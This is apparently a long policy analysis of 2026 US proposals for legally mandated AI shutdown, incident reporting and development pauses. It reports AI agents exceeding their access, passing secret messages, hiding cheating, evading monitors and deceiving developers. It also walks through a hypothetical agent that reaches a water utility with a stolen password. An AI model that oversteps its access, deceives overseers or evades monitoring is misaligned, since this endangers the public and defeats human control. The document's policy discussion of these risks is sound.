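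The secretary could issue a narrow order that restricts a model's use by one group or for one purpose, or that allows the model to run only with a particular safeguard. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knew of the order and helped the developer violate it, which could include a cloud provider. It would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the model's outputs.

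The process has two stages:

- **Provisional order.** The secretary needs only a preliminary determination. The company must get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. It then has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
- **Final order.** The secretary must make a written finding with facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

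At the hearing, the secretary must show the company the information behind the order and prove that the evidence is adequate. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once they are met. A company can apply to have an order lifted sooner and must get an answer within 14 days. Congress must receive a copy of each order within three days. Anthropic had none of these guarantees in June.

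The weakest protection is judicial review, because no judge could suspend a provisional order before a final order replaced it. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, a company might never get a court to review it. The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power is unconstitutional, but a company alleging retaliation would be challenging the secretary's motive, not the power. Courts usually require very clear wording before they accept that Congress has barred constitutional claims, so such a company might still get a hearing. Congress could remove the doubt by letting a judge review a provisional order within a few days.

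Once an order is final, the company can sue in the federal trial court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it.

Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, half the maximum in the AI Kill Switch Act. The threat of prison is a more effective deterrent for the biggest companies, since anyone who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could be sentenced to up to ten years. Most other violations carry a fine of up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general who have signed up to receive the reports could also sue.

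The bill would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the emergency section as the "exclusive means" of imposing such a restriction. That should discourage another improvised order like the one in June. But a future secretary could cite foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did, and argue that the order had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

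### Trahan's November revisions

The original bill leaves a wide gap between advising a company to fix a flaw and declaring an emergency. Trahan's revisions would let the government order specific corrections. For example, an official might require a company to remove an agent's access to certain passwords or repair a monitor that the agent had learned to evade. Customers could keep using the model in the meantime.

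A corrective order is a milder brake than a shutdown, so officials would probably be more willing to use it. A secretary who can only suspend a model may wait too long, because a mistaken suspension would do so much harm. But a corrective order would require more technical knowledge, since officials would need to know why the model is dangerous to order the right repair. If they guessed wrong, the company could comply fully and leave the flaw in place.

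The revisions also create an Office of AI Security within the Commerce Department and provide for independent evaluators, who could help with the diagnosis. Developers would have to report near misses, in which a dangerous event almost happens, and cases in which models deceive them.

The July text already covers deception, but only if a model uses it to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company could easily convince itself that a small deception did not meet that standard. A broader reporting duty would give officials earlier warning, but they would also have to sort through many more reports.

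Near misses are useful for the same reason. Disasters are rare, so a regulator that hears only about them learns slowly. But the definition of a near miss has to exclude routine errors, such as an agent trying a wrong password once.

### The SAFE AI Act outline

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is a proposal from Representatives Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah). It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use, and that outsiders would check their work.

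Jacobs described a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with civil penalties for violations. "Serious and immediate" sounds broader than H.R. 9925's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A model about to shut down a single hospital might meet the first standard but not the second. But a legal definition could make the two almost identical, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

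The clearest difference from H.R. 9925 is that the SAFE AI Act would be a federal floor, so states could adopt stronger protections.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced H.R. 9477 on June 25, before the Hugging Face breach. According to Capitol Releases, his office said the government had no clear, formal way to learn when something went wrong with an AI system.

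The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The department could select models by their capabilities instead of computing power, so the law could cover a dangerous model that took relatively few operations to train. This would avoid the problem with H.R. 9925's fixed threshold, but developers would have no duty to report until the department decided.

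Developers would have seven days to report dangerous behavior or capabilities after they knew of them or reasonably believed they existed. The department would have to set a shorter deadline for imminent or continuing risks. Reportable behavior includes resisting shutdown, deceiving a model's operators and breaking into other systems. Reportable capabilities include those that could help people make weapons or greatly speed up AI research, so a company might have to report a model that had not behaved dangerously.

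The bill covers near misses. A developer must report an event that was reasonably likely to happen and would have posed a serious risk, if something other than its own safeguards prevented it. For instance, a company could not avoid reporting an attack just because the hacker gave up halfway and did no harm.

The bill encourages candor by limiting how the government can use the reports. Officials could use them to prevent a risk to the public, but not to regulate a developer or penalize it for the reported incident. Companies that failed to report could owe up to $2 million a day.

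This arrangement might conflict with corrective orders if Congress passed both. An order to repair an agent's access controls prevents a risk but also regulates the developer, so a company could argue that the department had no right to base the order on the company's own report. Congress would need to state which rule prevailed.

### One near miss under each proposal

Suppose a very large developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and, before releasing it, uses it as an agent to look for weaknesses in the company's own network. One night the agent finds a supplier's password, follows a connection into a city water utility and sends commands to change the chemicals in the water. By chance, the utility has disconnected its pumps for maintenance, so the commands have no effect. The developer's engineers find the commands in their logs at nine on Monday morning and cut off the agent's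 access to outside networks.

Under the original H.R. 9925, the company must report by nine on Thursday if it reasonably believes that a "critical safety incident" has occurred. The agent did not tamper with any weights, deceive the engineers or hurt anyone, so the incident could qualify only as a "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. A cautious company would report, but another might decide that it never lost control because its engineers stopped the agent as soon as they looked.

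If the company did not report the event, the under secretary might learn of it up to three months later, from the company's next summary of risks from internal use. An evaluator with access to the logs might find it sooner. If the company did report it, the under secretary could require a special assessment, and state attorneys general who had asked for incident reports would also learn of it.

The secretary could then consider an emergency order, because poisoned water could easily injure more than 50 people. But the company would argue that the danger ended when the engineers cut off the agent. If the secretary agreed, there would be no basis for an emergency order, even if nobody had fixed the flaw that let the agent out. The attorney general could sue if the company had broken its own framework, but a lawsuit would help only if the framework covered the flaw.

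Under Trahan's revisions, the event should count as a near miss, so the company would have to report it even though the pumps were off. The government could order a specific correction, perhaps barring agents from ever having access to suppliers' passwords. The company could keep using the model in the meantime. The final wording would have to specify the deadline for the report and how much danger would justify the order.

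The SAFE AI Act would also require incident reports, and its emergency power could stop the model if the danger was still immediate. The case for an order would be strong if other copies of the agent had the same access on Monday, but much weaker if the engineers had cut off every copy. The sponsors have not yet published the text that would determine whether a near miss counts as an incident and who would receive the report.

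H.R. 9477 has the clearest reporting requirements. If the Commerce Department had already designated the model, the company would have to report by the following Monday, or sooner if the risk was continuing. It would have to report the attempt to get into the utility's systems. It would also have to report the near miss, because maintenance, not its safeguards, had prevented the harm. For an imminent or continuing risk, the department would have to tell congressional leaders and the chairs of six committees within 48 hours. The department could investigate whether the company had reported properly, but the bill would not let it order the company to change the model or turn it off.

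Neither bill whose full text is available requires the developer to warn the utility. H.R. 9925 would require a report to law enforcement within 24 hours if a critical safety incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the police might then warn the utility. In July, Hugging Face had to discover the intrusion itself. A duty to warn the victim would be simple to add, and in this case the utility could use the information before federal officials had reviewed the report.

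### Criticism from advocates and companies

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called H.R. 9925 "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he saw flaws in it, according to Capitol Releases. Other supporters of regulation had more specific objections.

*Congress moves at tech pace* argues that officials would learn a lot under the bill but could act only on very large events. The water utility example supports this. In the bill's defense, a high threshold makes it harder for a hostile secretary to suspend a company's models on a pretext. Corrective orders are a good compromise, because officials could act on smaller dangers without gaining an easy way to shut down a company they disliked. Officials could still harass a company with a series of petty or expensive corrections, so these orders also need written reasons and prompt court review.

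A second objection concerns who sets the standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate in September to have the government set them. H.R. 9925 partly meets that demand by setting federal minimum requirements for frameworks that the companies write themselves. This lets a company adapt its framework to a new model faster than an agency can revise a regulation. But if the federal minimum only listed the topics that a framework must cover, the companies would still be setting their own standards.

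ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* also points out that an independent market for checking AI safety does not yet exist. It proposes that the government do the checking at first and gradually hand it over to approved private firms. H.R. 9925 would rely on private evaluators from the start, hired by the companies they evaluate. Evaluators would have to prove their independence, and they could lose their licenses if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe. But the bill also protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That may persuade cautious firms to enter a risky business, but it removes one reason to be thorough. ARI's approach seems better because government testers could start before the first private evaluator had a license.

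The government would need staff for that. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July text creates an under secretary but does not establish an office for the position, authorize funding or grant special hiring power, and that it gives very little authority to charge fees. Yet the under secretary would have to write several complicated rules in 180 days. Trahan's revisions supply the missing structure with an Office of AI Security, but that office would still need money and people. The department's existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation could do some of the work sooner.

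The FRONTIER Act omits the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives them no way to report violations. An employee could still confidentially report a critical safety incident, as any member of the public could, but might lose their job for doing so. In the water utility example, that employee might be the only person outside management who knew about the incident, which makes the missing protections one of the most damaging omissions in the bill.

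Companies have mostly argued about the form of regulation. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing before release, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI wanted the rules to depend on what models can do, whereas H.R. 9925 uses computing power.

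Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than H.R. 9925 and wrote that it arguably made stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. A milder form of this criticism could apply to H.R. 9925, which would make its emergency section the only federal route for addressing imminent catastrophic risks. If a court read this ban on other routes broadly, officials would lose tools they might otherwise use against a model trained with too little computing power to be covered by the bill. On its face, the ban protects only frontier models, so Congress could resolve the ambiguity by adding a clarifying sentence.

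The Hugging Face breach led Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, to seek a further change to the bill. He wanted to add rules on containing models during testing and hoped for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed no action after the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

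## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and a halt to development

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on September 23, 2026, a week after Sanders's closed briefing for senators. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI development, and create a federal department to write the rules for resuming it. Sanders and Casar want to stop companies from building more capable models before a dangerous system exists, whereas the shutdown and reporting bills were written on the assumption that this work will continue.

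### What the bill would ban

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, as Stan (2026) explained in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. One covers any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work. The other covers any system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

The first definition was broader in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 3 summary in which Sanders and Casar included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The change matters because current models already match people at a lot of programming and office work. Even the narrower wording would be hard for courts to apply, since a model may write better legal memos than most adults but worse ones than a good lawyer.

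The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and a system needs only one to fall under the ban, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). From that article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the list includes the capacity to:

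- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- circumvent restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans; and
- modify its own functions.

No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. The ban would therefore cover a model like the research prototype OpenAI was testing in July, which the AI Kill Switch Act probably would not cover.

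### The pause and the new department

The pause would apply to systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill. Ten thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days. At $3 per chip-hour, the computing would cost roughly $8 million, so the pause would affect many companies well behind the leading developers.

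The halt would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, Stan reported. Few agencies fill every post, so someone would have to decide what "fully staffed" means. A president who disliked AI regulation could prolong the halt by neglecting the department, or end it early by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules. The Department of Homeland Security opened two months after Congress created it in 2002, but it took over existing agencies. The AI department would have to recruit specialists whom AI companies pay far more.

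After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. This release test is much stricter than the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which gives officials no power to reject a model as unsafe. A board of experts would advise the department. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, adds that the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. An inspector couldn't easily verify that a model had been destroyed, because every copy of its weights would have to be deleted.

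People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty". According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, but an engineer who trains a larger version of a model that can already hack would struggle to claim they didn't expect the new one to hack too.

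Dissolution would deter a large company far more than the AI Kill Switch Act's fines. It might be hard to impose, though, because a judge may hesitate to close a company with millions of customers over one training run.

### Why a switch may come too late

The sponsors' main example is the July breach. More than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Sanders's office. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the agents also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions. A more capable system might avoid detection for longer, or disable the switch before anyone tried to use it.

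Progress could also become too fast for regulators. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can do AI research by itself, companies could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and progress might outpace society's capacity to adapt. Suppose a model designs a better successor in two months, and that successor designs the next in one month. A regulator whose tests take three months would always be testing an obsolete model while the company was already using the newest one internally.

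That acceleration is not certain. Better models do better research, but the easiest discoveries come first, and experiments still take time and computing power. Progress might speed up for a while and then level off. The case for a halt is that regulators who wait to find out may not get another chance to intervene if the acceleration continues.

The sponsors also argue that companies will not stop by themselves. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt or pause work if a model's dangers exceeded what their safeguards could handle, and the sponsors say none has taken meaningful steps to honor this. That claim is overstated, since OpenAI stopped all training of its prototype in July, although it did so after the breach. Each company still decides for itself when its promise applies. Casar said that relying on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other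 industry".

Some of the companies' employees support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games."

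### Whether the bill would outlaw models already on sale

Reason objects that the bill would punish developers for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done, and that the precursor list already describes today's models. The sponsors' own press release says that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list.

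Anthropic's Mythos 5 broke into a real organization's systems during a test, which supports the point about hacking. The June jailbreak of a related model, Claude Fable 5, is weaker evidence because a defender of the bill could argue that writing attack code on request is not the same as breaking into a computer.

The evidence on AI research is almost as strong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A court might decide that "automate" means doing the whole job without people, which would exclude current models. But it would have more difficulty finding that a model did not "greatly accelerate" the work if the model was responsible for most of a doubling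 in speed.

The capacity to deceive humans covers even more systems, including models far weaker than the frontier. Almost any chatbot can bluff in a card game or play a dishonest character convincingly. Because the trait is a capacity, a chatbot would have it even if it lied only when the user asked it to. Reason's criticism is therefore correct for at least these traits.

In response to concerns about the bill's scope, Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke of possible medical breakthroughs. A program that reads X-rays would probably not be paused. But a tool that designs proteins for new medicines might also help someone design a biological weapon, and general-purpose models would still have the other traits.

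The sponsors could also point to the department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that companies might repair some models instead of deleting them. Removing a model's ability to hack would be difficult, because finding and fixing a software flaw takes much the same skill as finding and exploiting one.

Congress could instead use the traits to trigger a closer review. Stan reported that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign, which sounds more like a reason to investigate than a crime. Congress could also choose to ban only abilities that exceed a measured level, set above that of models now on sale. Sanders might reject that, since he believes the companies are already losing control of their current models.

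### The objection that other countries would continue

If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, the bill might change who built superintelligence without preventing it. The United States would give up the economic and military benefits of leading in AI, along with much of its influence over how other countries make AI safe. President Trump told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders had introduced an earlier moratorium proposal in March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards. An April opinion piece in the *Washington Examiner*, *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, argued against that proposal on the grounds that China was not slowing down.

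People who want regulation share some of this concern. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023 and can imagine a pause lasting several years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a permanent ban by one country. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping.

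The sponsors reply that their bill would make pursuing international agreements official US policy. The AI department would work with the State Department to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and the government would use export controls to hold back countries that refused. Sanders also urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi. British lawmakers have a similar bill, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

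The best answer to Trump is that winning does little good if the winner can't control what it has built. His claim that the United States leads China "by a lot" also suggests that a short pause would do less harm than he implies. The bill's weakness is that the American pause would begin immediately, while a treaty could take years, and the pause could end without one. Critics, including some in the technology industry, have told Casar that they oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. A pause with a fixed limit, which Congress could extend if other countries joined, would meet much of this objection.

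### A ban on recursive self-improvement

In November, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He then said on the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be "a really important priority" in the next Congress and might win Republican support, Reason reported.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already planned a similar bill. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed and add criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, also treats automated AI research as urgent enough for Congress to act, and proposes a special committee drawn from both chambers.

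The narrower ban would leave most uses of AI alone and target recursive self-improvement, which could make a later off switch useless. But the ban needs to define that term. When an interviewer asked Casar how it would work, he pointed to the Sanders–Casar bill, which uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code, including code for training new models. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a training program more efficient. The agent tests 40 changes overnight and keeps the best three, and the engineer approves them. If the law treats this as recursive self-improvement, it would stop most frontier development, much like the full pause. If the engineer's approval makes the process legal, a company could comply by paying someone to approve changes without reviewing them.

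A regulator would therefore learn very little from counting lines of code. Knowing who makes the important decisions would be more useful. Companies could log which experiments an agent chose, how long it worked between reviews and how often reviewers rejected its choices. A person who approves 500 changes a day without rejecting any is probably not in control.

Regulators would also have to measure how fast AI is improving, because the danger comes from progress too fast for people to follow. They would need to estimate how fast the models would have improved without AI's help, which is hard because the company may also have bought more chips and hired more researchers. A company could run a trial in which half its staff worked without AI, but it would be reluctant to slow them down. Even METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than open-ended research.

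Computing power is the easiest thing to inspect. The law could limit how much computing power AI agents may use for AI research without a person approving each experiment, and inspectors could compare the company's logs with data center records. The limit would be crude. Companies might label research as product development, and better agents would achieve more with the same chips, so regulators would need to lower the limit regularly. No single test can show that a laboratory has begun recursive self-improvement, so an enforceable ban would probably have to rely on such limits together with the logs.

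Sanders has continued to press for the broader bill. In a Senate speech in early December, he called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). The bill had not become law by then. If the sponsors have to reintroduce it in January, it and Casar's narrower ban would both still need some Republican votes in the Senate.

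## Whether safety brakes belong in statute

Frontier developers already face pressure without an act of Congress. They have made public promises, the White House reviews some of their models, two large states have passed laws, and anyone they harm can sue. Opponents of a federal brake law can argue that this pressure is enough, or that agencies could fill the gaps faster than Congress would.

| Route | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Does it require a shutdown ability? |
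|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Each company | Nobody directly, though regulators can pursue a company that deceives its customers | No |
| Executive order of June 2026 | The president | Nobody, because taking part is voluntary | No |
| Agency rules under existing law | The agency, within limits that Congress and the courts set | The agency | Not for frontier models in general |
| Liability | Judges, state legislatures or Congress | Injured people, through lawsuits | No, but lacking one could count against a developer |
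| California's SB 53 | The state legislature, or Congress by preemption | The state attorney general | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state legislature, or Congress by preemption | The state attorney general | No |

### What the companies have promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised the Biden White House that they would make sure their AI products were safe before releasing them. Some of the promises called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that these did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. None of the promises concerned shutting a model down.

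President Trump took a similar approach on September 29, 2026, when he signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", work with an independent outside auditor and have a committee of each company's board review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), which means that no court can enforce it. He planned to name one person and a committee of about ten to oversee it.

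Companies sometimes stop voluntarily. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was sometimes choosing not to train a model. A company can make such decisions quickly, without waiting for an agency to interpret a definition. But in June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a security alert, and nobody outside the company could overrule them. A promise to stop is also hardest to keep when a competitor is about to release something better. A law that applied to every developer would reduce that pressure.

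Promises also leave outsiders dependent on a company's goodwill for information. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out in *The people building the most powerful AI* (2026) that OpenAI decided when the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face breach and what they could examine. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have since agreed to give independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Carson called that meaningful progress, but he wants the law to guarantee it. He would also require companies to report serious incidents during internal testing and preserve the logs.

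### The executive order and the government's requests

The main federal review program is voluntary too. Trump created it on June 2, 2026, with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

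The order does not require developers to be able to stop a model, and it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance before release. It also creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

In practice, the government has had more influence than the order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. On June 26, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the program is voluntary "in name only", because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish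 it.

The think tank can't prove that OpenAI complied out of fear, since the company may have wanted good relations with the government anyway. But officials still delayed a major release by almost two weeks without a statute or a published test. Such a request works quickly, but it affects only the release, and a company that agrees to it has no order to challenge in court.

Without a statute, federal oversight of AI also depends on who is president. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The next president could end Trump's program just as quickly, and companies could withdraw from their agreements with the government. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes one such agreement, which lets the Commerce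 Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of the three companies' models.

### What agencies and courts can do already

An agency can write binding rules only where Congress has given it the power. No agency has general authority over frontier models, but some regulate the industries that use them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. It could probably use them to require that grid operators have a way to disconnect an AI system from their controls, which would achieve part of Microsoft's 2023 plan without a new statute. The Food and Drug Administration can order the recall of a dangerous medical device, including software that qualifies as one.

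These powers cover how utilities and hospitals use AI, but not what happens on the developer's servers. No industry regulator was responsible for overseeing the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

An agency could try to stretch an older law to cover frontier models, as the Commerce Department did in June. This has been riskier since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A court might decide during an emergency that the agency lacked the power it was using.

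Lawsuits can push an industry to adopt a safety device even when no statute requires it, because companies without the device risk having to pay damages. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios then, but the court decided that a whole industry could be careless. A court could reason the same way about an AI developer that had no means of stopping its model.

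Someone would have to be hurt first, though, and would then have to prove that a working switch would have prevented the harm. A catastrophe might also cost far more than the developer could pay, which would leave the developer with too little reason to prevent it. Congress could at least make such cases easier to bring. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft to do that, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, and Senator Hawley had announced his own liability plan a week earlier.

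### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

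Under SB 53, a company must explain in its framework how it would respond to a critical incident. The company could include a shutdown procedure, but the law does not require one. SB 1047, the earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required one.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators dropped that ban in negotiations with Hochul.

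Both states therefore considered a legal brake but settled for disclosure requirements. Their laws are still the strongest binding rules American frontier developers face, and they give officials some of the early information any shutdown order would depend on. But state officials usually can't see classified intelligence about a threat. If one state ordered a hosted model offline, the company might also find it easier to stop the service for everyone, as Anthropic did in June when it could not identify foreign users, than to cut off only that state's users.

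### What a federal statute would add

The simplest argument for a statute is that no law now requires every frontier developer in the country to keep a shutdown capability and prove that it works. Congress could impose that duty. No agency can impose it on the whole industry under existing law, and no state has done so.

A statute could also settle who may act in an emergency. The Center for American Progress distrusts the Trump administration, yet it wants Congress to consider giving presidents a temporary power to restrict a model. It would require disclosure and court review, and perhaps let Congress override the restriction, whichever law the president relied on. Its proposal is consistent with its distrust because the June letter showed that officials can already stop a model without clear rules for doing so.

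The remaining advantage of a statute is that it lasts. A shutdown system for models spread across several cloud providers takes time to build and test, and a company is less likely to pay for one if the requirement may disappear after the next election. Federal policy on releasing models changed direction within ten days in June 2026.

The best reason to hesitate before putting safety brakes in statute is that bad laws last too. The computing threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill was out of date little more than a year after the senators introduced the bill, and only Congress could have changed it.

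### The cost, China and doubt about the danger

Trump objects that regulation would hold the industry back. On the day he signed the accord, he promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI, which he expected to outdo the industrial revolution. Two weeks earlier, in the social media post where he called AI doom a hoax, he asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also wrote in that post, which Solender linked to, that President Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing" to stand in AI's way.

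China does regulate AI, however. Since 2023 it has required security assessments and registration for many chatbots that companies offer to the public, largely to control political content. These rules show that a country can require approval before release and still compete, but not that China takes loss of control seriously.

The burden a brake would impose depends on which kind Congress chose. A company that runs its own model can already stop its servers, so a shutdown duty would mostly require drills, separate credentials and an accurate list of running copies. Those requirements are unlikely to decide the race with China. A slow test before release could affect the race more, and a long pause in development could affect it a great deal. Critics who cite China against every bill are treating a modest engineering requirement like a moratorium.

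Someone who considers human extinction far-fetched has good reason to oppose a pause, which imposes burdens immediately whether or not the danger is real. They have less reason to oppose a shutdown order, which doesn't affect customers until something goes wrong. The case for shutdown orders also doesn't depend on superintelligence, because AI agents have already broken into companies during tests.

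*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson has played down his own role and spoken of a "partnership" with AI companies. Partnership may be enough for testing and sharing information, but it is a weak basis for an emergency order, because the government would need one mainly when a company disagreed.

### Broad standards and stock-market circuit breakers

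Representative Lieu would address outdated definitions by putting broad standards in the statute and letting agencies write the details. Saxena reported that Lieu's model is HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law. In that law, Congress gave itself three years to pass detailed privacy rules and told the health department to write them if it didn't. Congress missed the deadline, so the department wrote the rules. They set a federal minimum, so stricter state privacy laws remain in force.

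Stock markets offer a closer comparison, because they have an actual emergency brake. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. (The first two halts do not apply near the end of the day.)

These numbers are in the exchanges' own rulebooks, not in any act of Congress, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approved them. The commission's authority comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which also gives it emergency powers. It can suspend trading in a single stock for up to ten business days or, if the president does not object, close a whole exchange for up to 90 days.

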